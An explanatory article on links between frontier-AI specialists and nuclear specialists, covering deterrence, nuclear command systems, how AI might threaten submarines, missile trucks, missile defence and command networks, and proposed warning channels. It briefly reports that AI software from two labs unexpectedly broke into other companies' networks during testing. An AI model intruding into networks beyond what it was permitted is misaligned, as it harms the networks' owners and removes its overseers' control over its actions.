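# Communication channels between AI experts and nuclear experts

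## AI specialists, nuclear specialists and the proposal to connect them

Communication channels between AI experts and nuclear experts pass information between people who build or test advanced artificial intelligence and people who plan for, operate or negotiate over nuclear weapons. Some are regular meetings, within one country or between countries. Others are message links between governments, of a kind that dates from the Cold War. Interest in these channels grew in 2025 and 2026 because of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the laboratories that build them. Several writers on security argued that an advance in frontier AI might endanger a country's nuclear forces, or that a rival might mistake an AI accident for an attack. The AI experts who would notice such an advance first seldom talk to the nuclear experts who would understand its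 consequences.

### Deterrence, second strike and command

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making its consequences look too harmful or too uncertain. In nuclear deterrence, the threatened consequence is nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gave an example to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes long interviews about AI and other global risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy follows the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis in arguing that, between nuclear powers, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power.

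The threat only works if the state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. Britain, for example, keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines. An attacker could destroy every naval base in the country and still face retaliation from whichever submarine was on patrol.

Winter-Levy gave the interview with Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer who formerly directed technology and national security policy at the White House. Lalwani listed three ways a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival had left. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think all three will stay very hard even with much better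 AI, but Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders receive warning and give orders to nuclear forces. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. The American version consists of more than 150 separate systems. If a missile left a silo in Russia, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the launch, ground radars would track the missile, and command centres would pass what they knew to the president. As Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, only the president can order a launch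 in reply, and proves his or her identity with an authenticator that officials call the "biscuit". A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and all these steps have to fit into that period, which leaves little time to judge whether a strange signal means war or a fault.

States also plan for the failure of NC3. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an instruction to retaliate.

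Inadvertent escalation is the unintended worsening of a conflict through accident or misreading. It nearly happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, but American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so some details may yet change.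 One person using AI misidentified a cargo, and two nuclear powers came close to a confrontation at sea, although no AI system had run out of control and neither government sought a conflict. Biddle complains that the public debate about rogue AI overlooks this more mundane danger, and on this evidence the complaint is fair.

### Who the specialists are

The AI specialists are the researchers who train frontier models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the evaluators who test what those models can do. Some evaluators work inside the companies, others at public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. These specialists know before anyone else can what an unreleased model can do, how fast its abilities are rising, and how it goes wrong. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal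 testing. A nuclear planner would presumably want to hear about that early, and to ask someone who was there whether the same system might get into a military network.

AI specialists mostly lack knowledge of how nuclear forces survive. For example, Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, said that finding truck-mounted missiles sounded like "the perfect problem for AI to solve", and was then surprised by how much a defender could do with netting over a road. People in AI nevertheless borrow freely from nuclear theory. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) cites the proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of pre-emptive sabotage deters states from trying to dominate AI, and calls the analogy provocative. An AI researcher cannot gain the missing knowledge just by reading, because governments keep the details of NC3 secret. Whether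 a given skill in hacking or image analysis would matter depends on those details.

The term "nuclear experts" covers strategists at universities and think tanks, physicists and engineers at the weapons laboratories, officers who operate the forces, and diplomats who negotiate limits on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 people whom the institute, an American nonprofit, picked from over 100 applicants for a training programme in AI. They include people who brief senior generals on nuclear weapons, evaluate missile crews, serve as secretary to NATO's nuclear planning committee, develop ways to verify future arms control agreements, and design war games about escalation. Several come from weapons laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Some manage the secure lines between the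 United States and other governments at the State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and of all the jobs in the field, theirs come closest to professional use of the channels discussed here.

Nuclear specialists have thought extensively about mutual vulnerability and how to keep a crisis from escalating. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls nuclear deterrence theory the richest work in strategic studies on such questions, and recommends that anyone worried about AI and stability read it with discernment. Jones also credits these specialists with a practical skill, building norms between competitors.

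Nuclear specialists lack contact with AI technology. *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the programme, described policy debates as moving faster than practitioners' direct exposure to how developers build, test and deploy modern AI. Sahil Shah, who leads the programme, wants nuclear practitioners to judge AI systems by how they behave in the real world, "not how we imagine them to". On a page of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which funds the programme, Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network called it still unusual for nuclear experts to have a background in machine learning, "and vice versa". In December 2026, Panda (2026) wrote in *One Nuclear Policy Thinker’s Approach to AI Use* that a meeting of leaders in the non-governmental nuclear field had left the impression that most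 were not yet using AI deeply even in their own work.

No one quoted here has measured the gap, and much of their testimony comes from people who run or fund efforts to close it. Rodriguez's remark that there was "just like no dialogue" between the fields is an overstatement, since American and Chinese experts, for example, have met to discuss AI and national security since 2019. But people from both fields agree that contact is limited, and Panda, who uses AI heavily, has no obvious reason to make colleagues look out of date. It therefore seems safe to accept that the fields have little contact.

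### What Winter-Levy and Lalwani propose

The best-known case for connecting AI and nuclear specialists is "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Winter-Levy and Lalwani. They explained it at length in the interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 24 November 2025 and posted in March 2026.

They argue that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even a country far ahead in AI cannot simply impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival, however rich or well armed AI makes it. If AI undermines deterrence, the leading country could threaten and coerce its adversaries as no state can today. Understanding what is at stake in the AI race therefore requires knowing whether AI will undermine deterrence, and neither group of specialists can answer that alone. Winter-Levy said that AI experts are best placed to understand the emerging technology but are not experts on deterrence,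 while nuclear experts know deterrence but are "not necessarily entirely on top of the frontier of AI breakthroughs".

They conclude that deterrence will probably survive. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying every weapon, could never rehearse the attack, and would face a rival developing countermeasures. The case for dialogue rests on the ways this conclusion could be wrong.

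Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, there is a window of vulnerability, in which a new capability threatens a state's nuclear forces and the state has not yet caught up. Such a window could open because AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months (a "fast takeoff"), or merely because a bureaucracy is slow. It may also open without the threatened state noticing. Rivals can see a country covering the ocean floor with sensors, but they may notice nothing if it uses better AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals that it already collects.

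The other reason applies even if no window ever opens. States that fear for their second strike will try to protect it, and some protective measures make retaliation more certain but also make accidents and mistakes more likely. Crews may drive missile trucks faster, commanders may cut back on radio signals to avoid interception, and leaders may delegate launch authority to lower ranks in case an enemy interferes with NC3. Winter-Levy was careful not to sound optimistic about a world in which deterrence survives through such measures.

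They make two sets of recommendations. For a fast takeoff, Lalwani asked governments to take the possibility seriously even if they think it improbable, to monitor for it, and to employ people who understand AI capabilities and can apply that knowledge to nuclear policy. Ideally, AI experts and nuclear experts would also talk to each other, including officials and staff of the frontier laboratories. Lalwani offered a thought experiment in which the president is told that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asked whether the president would believe it. The example suggests that the president would need advice both from someone who knows how such systems fail and from someone who knows how China hides missiles.

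The second set consists of what Lalwani called "no-regrets moves", worth making however fast AI develops:

- include AI experts alongside nuclear experts in policy processes
- review nuclear systems rigorously for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, above all in cyberspace
- take care with public talk of racing to advanced AI or of being first to a wonder weapon, since it can feed nuclear competition
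- maintain channels of communication that reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, pursue arms control talks harder, and strengthen the ethical, political and legal constraints on using nuclear weapons

This advice is sensible, but it is hard to object to partly because it is so general. The interview does not specify who in a laboratory would tell whom in government, what sort of result would be worth reporting, or how quickly. The last piece of advice has also become harder to follow since November 2025. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records both events and concludes that agreements on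 AI in the nuclear domain may now have better prospects than agreements on other nuclear matters.

### Four channels under one word

"Dialogue" and "channels of communication" can refer to at least four arrangements, which involve different people, work at different speeds and serve different purposes. Success with one is weak evidence that another will succeed.

A domestic channel would connect researchers and evaluators at AI laboratories with nuclear planners, weapons scientists and officials in the same country. They would talk regularly in peacetime, and also whenever a new model did something of military importance, so that the government learned of a danger while it still had time to adapt. Jones suggests inviting AI company staff to nuclear policy workshops as an easy first step. Panda and Long (2026) wrote the preparatory papers for a similar step, a meeting of AI and nuclear specialists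 under the Federation of American Scientists.

Such reporting can help a government target its rival's forces as well as protect its own. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which means being able to strike an adversary's nuclear forces in order to reduce the harm they could do. Winter-Levy describes the policy as still disputed, with most academics opposed to it. If a government that follows the policy learns that a model can pick out missile trucks in satellite images, the people who protect American forces will see a warning and the people who choose targets will see an opportunity. A home channel makes a government better informed but does not by itself reassure the rival.

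That is a job for talks between experts from rival states. Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks include only officials, track 1.5 talks bring officials together with private experts, and track 2 talks include only private experts. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since October 2019. Talks like these recur over years and take place in calm periods. Because private experts cannot commit a government to anything, they are freer to try out definitions and suggest ideas that officials may later take up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds that nuclear-armed states have held no sustained discussions on how each will keep humans in control of nuclear decisions,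 although most discussion of AI and nuclear weapons starts from the principle of human control.

Governments exchange routine notifications, usually through dedicated offices. A notification is a message in an agreed format that tells another state about an event it might misread, beforehand where possible. The standard case is a missile launch like China's test over the Pacific in July 2026. A foreign radar operator who already knows the time and direction of a launch has less reason for alarm. The exchange requires little trust and no improvisation. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes extending the practice of sharing information to military systems that use machine learning, through an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

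A hotline is a standing direct link between governments or militaries, for use once something has already gone wrong. The people at either end are leaders, commanders or their immediate staff. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese participants in one expert dialogue worry about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. At that point, a monthly meeting or a standard form is useless unless somebody can also answer questions by telephone.

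Notifications and hotlines are both confidence-building measures: they stop short of treaty limits but make a state's conduct easier for others to interpret. Lonergan (2026) stresses in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that such measures are voluntary, do not restrain any state's AI programme and have no enforcement. Lonergan applies the term to the newest arrangement, a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which the White House announced after the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026. An AI incident channel, through which one government can tell another about a serious malfunction or unauthorized act of an AI system, falls between a notification and a hotline. A state can give advance notice of a missile test because the test is scheduled, but it can report a malfunction only afterwards, perhaps while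 the other side is already deciding how to respond.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani explicitly call for the domestic channel and, in more general terms, for links between governments. In the interview, they do not mention talks between AI experts from rival states. But these arrangements depend on one another. For example, an American official might call Beijing to say that an intrusion was caused by a malfunctioning AI system and was not an attack. The official must first have learned this from the company that runs the system, within minutes and in terms that military staff can use. The Chinese officer who takes the call must then have some reason to believe it.

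## Which AI advances could threaten nuclear forces, and how much warning matters

Most AI advances have no bearing on nuclear deterrence. A model that writes better software or proves harder theorems doesn't affect a submarine on patrol unless someone uses that skill to find the submarine, block its orders or stop its missiles. A channel that passed every impressive AI result to nuclear planners would therefore be nearly useless, so its designers need some idea of what to look for. The four main ways AI might weaken a second strike are finding submarines, finding truck-mounted missiles, shooting down missiles, and breaking into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

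Missiles in silos need less discussion, because attackers already know where the silos are. Their owners rely on hardened silos and launch on warning, which means firing the missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy warheads land.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest target. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the low-frequency sound that travels far gets lost in ocean noise. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

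AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence. One sensor might pick up a faint sound, another a small magnetic disturbance, and a radar satellite a slight wake on the surface. None of these would convince a human analyst, but a machine-learning system might learn which combinations indicate a submarine. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* finds a physical limit on almost every sensor. Magnetic signals fade with the cube of distance, so even a very sensitive detector that China developed in 2017 reaches only about 6 kilometres. Laser satellites can pick out a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but cloud blocks them. Radar satellites work through cloud, but they detect the wake, and a slow, deep submarine hardly leaves one. Neither can see under sea ice. Pimpale's case depends on using all the sensors together, with underwater drones to follow whatever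 the satellites find.

Something like this has happened before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and the US Navy listened for them there with microphones on the seabed. The Soviet navy later adopted longer-range missiles and kept its submarines in "bastions", home waters that its ships could guard. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that even in the mid-1980s, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviets adapted slowly and were vulnerable for a time, but doubts that they were ever vulnerable enough for a splendid first strike.

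Russia and China still use bastions. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describe them as full of fixed and mobile sensors, with ships and aircraft ready to attack an intruder or lay mines. A navy can also send its submarines deeper, run them more slowly, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the new sensors and drones can protect missile submarines as well as threaten them.

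In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found a real but incremental improvement only in the use of AI to process passive sonar, which detects submarines by listening. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are safe today. However, improvements in sonar processing are hard for other governments to monitor. A government can watch a rival launch laser satellites, which have little military use except hunting submarines, but it can't see a rival install better software behind its existing microphones.

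### Finding missile trucks

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. In peacetime the trucks mostly sit in garrisons at known locations, so an attacker would need to track them only if Russia or China had already become worried enough to send them out.

AI has a more obvious use against mobile missile launchers on land than it does at sea. Satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts already produce more data than human analysts can read, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training an AI system to recognise them. The system would not have to locate each launcher exactly, because an attacker could cover a small enough search area with nuclear warheads. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute report, concluded that the United States and others were already gaining the ability to attack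 nuclear forces that depend on movement for their safety.

By contrast, MacDonald calculated in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a network of radar satellites able to track the trucks would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also concluded that countermeasures that are cheap or already available would defeat the network. Pimpale expects AI to make satellites much cheaper, but nets, decoys and tunnels would still work against them, and Pimpale concedes that a defender can build these countermeasures fairly quickly.

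The 2026 war with Iran suggests how hard it is to destroy hidden weapons before they can be fired. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, and hit more than 13,000 targets. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a contest lasting months, in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead could destroy them. These were conventional weapons, and a small drone is easier to hide than a truck carrying a nuclear missile. Still, an attacker attempting a splendid first strike would have only minutes or hours to destroy its targets.

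Outside observers can easily count new radar satellites but can't see the software that analyzes their images. The Iran war suggests that armed forces already use such software routinely.

### Missile defence

A missile defence system has to find and destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If operators fired four at every incoming missile, and each interceptor hit or missed independently of the others, they would stop any given missile about 96 per cent of the time. But they would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, and China alone has hundreds. The chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63 per cent.

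AI could help to tell real warheads from decoys and predict where they are going. Pimpale's bigger claim is that AI could make interceptors cheap enough to be worth building. In an example in the shorter article, Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender always runs out of money first. If AI took over design, paperwork and management, and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the defender could rationally keep building them. A superpower might then afford around 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

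The company accounts that Pimpale cites do not support the tenfold fall in price that the example needs just to break even. Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which launch satellites, devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent to administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of these costs, between a third and a half of the total would remain, so the price would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing. Pimpale expects some savings there, because the parts in a $100,000 star tracker (a device that measures which way a satellite is facing) may cost only a few thousand dollars. The same may be true of most of an interceptor, but the accounts do not establish it.

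A state that wants to preserve its ability to retaliate also has inexpensive ways to counter missile defences. It can add decoys, fire many missiles at once, or use gliding weapons that manoeuvre in flight. It can alter its missile tests so that an AI system trained on them learns the wrong signatures. Or it can bypass the defences, as Russia hopes to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

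This route would be the hardest of the four to hide. Interceptors require factories and flight tests, and orbital interceptors would also require a large number of rocket launches. The United States is openly pursuing such a system, called Golden Dome.

### Cyberattack on NC3

An intruder in NC3 might only need to delay a warning or an order by several minutes for the attacker's missiles to arrive first. Winter-Levy called this the most plausible way for AI to affect NC3, but also the most uncertain. Pimpale agrees that AI helps most directly here, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence. Much of NC3 runs on old programs that almost certainly contain flaws, and Anthropic's model Mythos has shown that AI can find such flaws.

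Many nuclear networks are not connected to the internet. This gives them some protection, although the Stuxnet virus spread to isolated systems. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are primitive by modern standards and not on any network, so a hacker could only attack the systems around them, such as those that transmit launch orders. An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because a discovered attempt would look like the start of a war and would let the defender repair the flaw. The attacker has to practise on a replica, which can only be as accurate as its knowledge of a very secret network.

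Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, and identifies three characteristics that have confined them to tactical uses. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation, because some nuclear states have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. Britain has its letters of last resort, and Russia has the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which according to Pimpale passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if nobody can reach the leadership.

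The first sign of this capability would probably be a test result inside an AI company, such as a model breaking into an isolated network without human help. Satellites would never detect the capability's growth. AI evaluators therefore have more to tell nuclear planners about this route than about the other three.

### The dispute over whether deterrence survives

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that countermeasures will usually keep up. They cite Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at the research organisation RAND, who goes further, arguing that AI may help the hider more than the finder. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception* that the hider has complete data on its own forces, so it can train an AI system to produce convincing fakes of them, much as other systems produce photographs of people who do not exist. It can also add false features to its real radio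 traffic, so that the finder never gets a clean example to learn from. The finder has to work with noisy and incomplete data, some of it planted. Geist and Blumenthal expect "fog of war machines" that plan such deceptions automatically.

Their other argument concerns the software that combines reports from many sensors to track many targets. The problem is so hard that designers have to use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers, and a deceiver can look for those cases. The software also relies on assumptions about what the enemy might be doing, and wrong assumptions lead to wrong conclusions however intelligent the system is. The essay is from 2019 and its examples of AI are dated, but this last point does not depend on the state of the technology. RAND has maintained a similar position since. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*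 (Burdette 2026), which Geist helped write, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that exploit deception and large numbers.

Pimpale replies that the two sides will not have equally good AI. A country whose AI does most of its military research could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could think of the next. Pimpale estimates that such a country could have a usable first strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead, and that AI will reach the necessary level in the mid-2030s.

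The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and the bombers are on their airfields. The attacker then has to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from the attacker's own submarines near the coast would reach inland targets within about 10 minutes, but leaders would need at least 15 to understand what was happening and order a reply. Missile defence would intercept any missiles launched by the surviving forces. This removes much of the difficulty that Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe, because the attacker no longer has to find every weapon.

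The plan is hard to carry out because the attacker must put up huge numbers of satellites and interceptors over several years while the victim leaves its trucks in their garrisons. Pimpale suggests disguising the buildup, for example by quietly adding radar to the next generation of Starlink communications satellites, but admits that the secret might not last. A victim who notices can respond with fairly simple measures that require no advanced AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy therefore have the stronger argument about visible projects. Their argument is weaker for software, as they acknowledge, because a state may not know that it has anything to respond to.

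Goldstein and Salib consider what would follow if one country built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without taking a side on whether AGI would threaten nuclear deterrence. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", although it could win many more proxy wars. If AGI threatens deterrence, it endangers everyone, including the winner, because other states will take desperate measures to keep a working arsenal. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the related argument that racing increases the danger of nuclear instability and that it is doubtful the winner would dominate the losers.

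### How sure an attacker could be

Much of this dispute depends on how certain an attacker would need to be. Some simple arithmetic, using illustrative numbers, helps clarify this.

If an attacker has to find 100 weapons, and finds each with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the probability of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker will probably miss at least one. With a probability of 0.999 for each weapon, the chance of finding them all rises to about 0.90. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding them all, the attacker would have to miss no more than about one weapon in 10,000 on average.

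Missile defence makes the attacker much more likely to succeed. If the attacker can shoot down whatever two surviving weapons fire, a probability of 0.99 for each weapon gives a success rate of about 0.92 instead of 0.37. A nuclear planner should therefore worry more about a moderate improvement in detection if the rival is also building interceptors. This calculation suits trucks that carry a single missile, but a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine would probably be ruinous for the attacker.

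The errors would probably not be independent, since a kind of decoy that fools the software in one valley will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, the software finds either all 100 weapons or none. A 0.99 chance of finding each weapon is then also a 0.99 chance of finding them all, so the attacker succeeds far more often than with independent errors. The software still misses one weapon per attempt on average, because it has a 1 per cent chance of missing all 100. But an attacker who fails then faces retaliation from the whole arsenal, rather than from the one or two weapons that independent errors would usually leave.

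The attacker also cannot know that the figure is 0.99. It would have to estimate it from past observations, and the defender can change its habits overnight. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has a trick the attacker has never seen, which would save at least one weapon. An attacker with a 0.90 chance of finding everything without such a trick then has a chance of only about 0.81, and better sensors could not raise that above 0.90. Lalwani made this point to 80,000 Hours without the numbers, saying that a state could be certain where every weapon is only if it were certain that it had seen through every countermeasure.

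Not every government would insist on certainty, however. Supporters of damage limitation see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so they might think a system that found 95 weapons out of 100 was worth having. A monitoring channel that waited until an AI system was nearly perfect would report too late in those cases.

### How long a state would be exposed

Windows of vulnerability can be quantified in the same way. The leading state fields a new capability D months after an AI breakthrough. The threatened state learns of the breakthrough W months after it happens and then needs A months to adapt. It is exposed from month D until month W + A, so the window lasts W + A − D months. If that number is zero or negative, there is no window.

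| Illustrative case | D | A | W | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software breakthrough, late warning | 6 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Software breakthrough, early warning | 6 | 18 | 1 | 13 |
| Software breakthrough, immediate warning | 6 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| New satellites, answered with nets and decoys | 24 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| New satellites, answered with new submarines | 24 | 72 | 12 | 60 |

Each month of earlier warning shortens the window by a month, and 11 fewer months of exposure would be valuable. But warning alone may not close the window. In the software example, a state that hears of the breakthrough on the first day is still exposed for a year. To shorten that further, it has to adapt faster or start before the breakthrough, which is a reason to take precautions that make sense in any case, such as adding spare communication links and stocking decoys.

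The last two rows show how much depends on the choice of countermeasure. They are based partly on Pimpale, who thinks that even with excellent AI, new satellites would take at least a year or two and new submarines five to seven years. The six months for nets and decoys is a guess. A navy that can protect itself only by building a new class of submarine will be exposed for years, whatever warning it receives.

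The two camps also disagree about these quantities. Winter-Levy expects D to be long even in a fast takeoff, because armed forces must test a capability, rewrite their plans and learn to trust it, which together take longer than inventing it. Pimpale's argument implies that A may never end, because the leading state would defeat each new adaptation.

W is the least well defined of the three. The formula treats the breakthrough as an event with a date, but Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that a state could define reliable indicators of a rival approaching a tipping point in AI, or that armed forces would automatically adopt whatever researchers had developed. AI Frontiers compares AI with older weapons. An intelligence service can count ships and warheads and estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres, but even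 an accurate benchmark score would not show how a model performs in battle. A threatened state would probably grow suspicious over months, and its government might argue for some time about whether to act.

### Who would get the warning

A domestic channel shortens W for only one government. If an American company tells Washington that its model can detect camouflaged missile trucks, Russia and China, which own the trucks, learn nothing. They need the warning most, but the American government, which is best able to give it, has a reason to withhold it, because they would change the camouflage and the American advantage would disappear. Pimpale sees the same obstacle to a treaty, since the leading country has no incentive to sign one that benefits only the lagging country.

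The leading state does get some indirect protection from its own channel. Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If an American laboratory reports a dangerous capability as soon as it appears, and a Chinese laboratory reaches it seven months later, the United States is warned seven months before the Chinese breakthrough, so W is −7. With D = 6 and A = 18 as before, American forces would be exposed for five months, compared with 13 for a state that learned of a rival's breakthrough after one month. China is behind, so its own channel would not give it this advance warning.

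How long the lagging state has to wait depends mostly on whether the advance is visible. For sensor networks and interceptors, W is likely to be much shorter than D, and rivals may respond before the system does anything. Pimpale expects visible submarine-hunting equipment to provoke countermeasures, and compares this with China's response when the United States deployed THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea. For better software that analyses existing intelligence, D is short because the satellites and microphones are already in place, while W is long. Hidden advances therefore tend to produce the longest windows.

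Hidden advances are also harder to exploit, because a government cannot coerce a rival with a capability the rival doesn't know about. Pimpale distinguishes between displaying a capability and hiding it. A leading state that displays its capability might get its way without a war, but it gives the rival time to prepare. Hiding the capability keeps the rival unprepared, but the leading state gains only if it launches a nuclear attack, which few leaders would want to do. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and never used them to prevent the Soviet Union from getting its own. A more likely danger may be that the rival discovers a hidden advance during a crisis, and realises that its missile-carrying trucks have been visible to the other state for a year.

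### How a warning could do harm

A state that believes it is vulnerable may behave dangerously even if it is wrong. A 2018 World Economic Forum article quotes Geist's worry that new AI capabilities might make people think they will lose if they hesitate. In the 1950s, many Americans believed first in a "bomber gap" and then in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but according to AI Frontiers, both beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI capabilities are so hard to measure from outside that similar mistakes seem likely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, American commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment". A channel between AI experts and nuclear experts would make matters worse if it lent official weight to such reactions.

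According to Pimpale, states that merely believed AI could undermine their deterrent might build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions, rely more heavily on launch on warning, challenge each other's satellites, and target each other's AI and chip industries. They could do all of this before anyone had built a system that worked. China has already moved in this direction. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and a Chinese military document now accepts launch on warning. Fear of an American first strike was allegedly one of the reasons.

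Launch on warning relies heavily on sensors. In 1980, a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib discuss still riskier responses. A threatened country might delegate launch authority, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone enters a code at regular intervals. Either would substantially increase the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

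A threatened state may still benefit from learning of the danger early. Quieter submarines take years to build and decoys and tunnels might take months, but a leader can put forces on higher alert with a single order. A state with early warning can choose among all of these, while one that learns late has only the quick measures left, which are the most likely to cause an accident. Specific warnings are also more useful. A general who hears only that AI can now find mobile missiles can do little except raise the alert level, but one who hears that a certain kind of image analysis can detect missiles under a certain kind of camouflage net can have the army change the net.

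The general might not believe it, particularly if the message came from the other side. Geist and Blumenthal expect better deception to make the world more "jittery", because neither government could rule out that the other's openness was a high-tech deception. China would be just as suspicious of an American assurance that no AI system can find its submarines, even if the assurance were true.

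## How AI laboratories could report advances to nuclear specialists

A warning specific enough for a general to act on would have to come from people inside an AI company, most of whom have never met a nuclear planner. On 10 February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and charitable funders met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk, including how the two fields could share what they know. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945, hosted the meeting and summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

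Several speakers described the two fields' ignorance of each other as a "translation problem". Because of it, policymakers often cannot write precise rules for current models, and AI developers often cannot foresee how their systems would behave in a nuclear crisis. The two groups also have different assumptions and incentives, so a shared glossary would not be enough.

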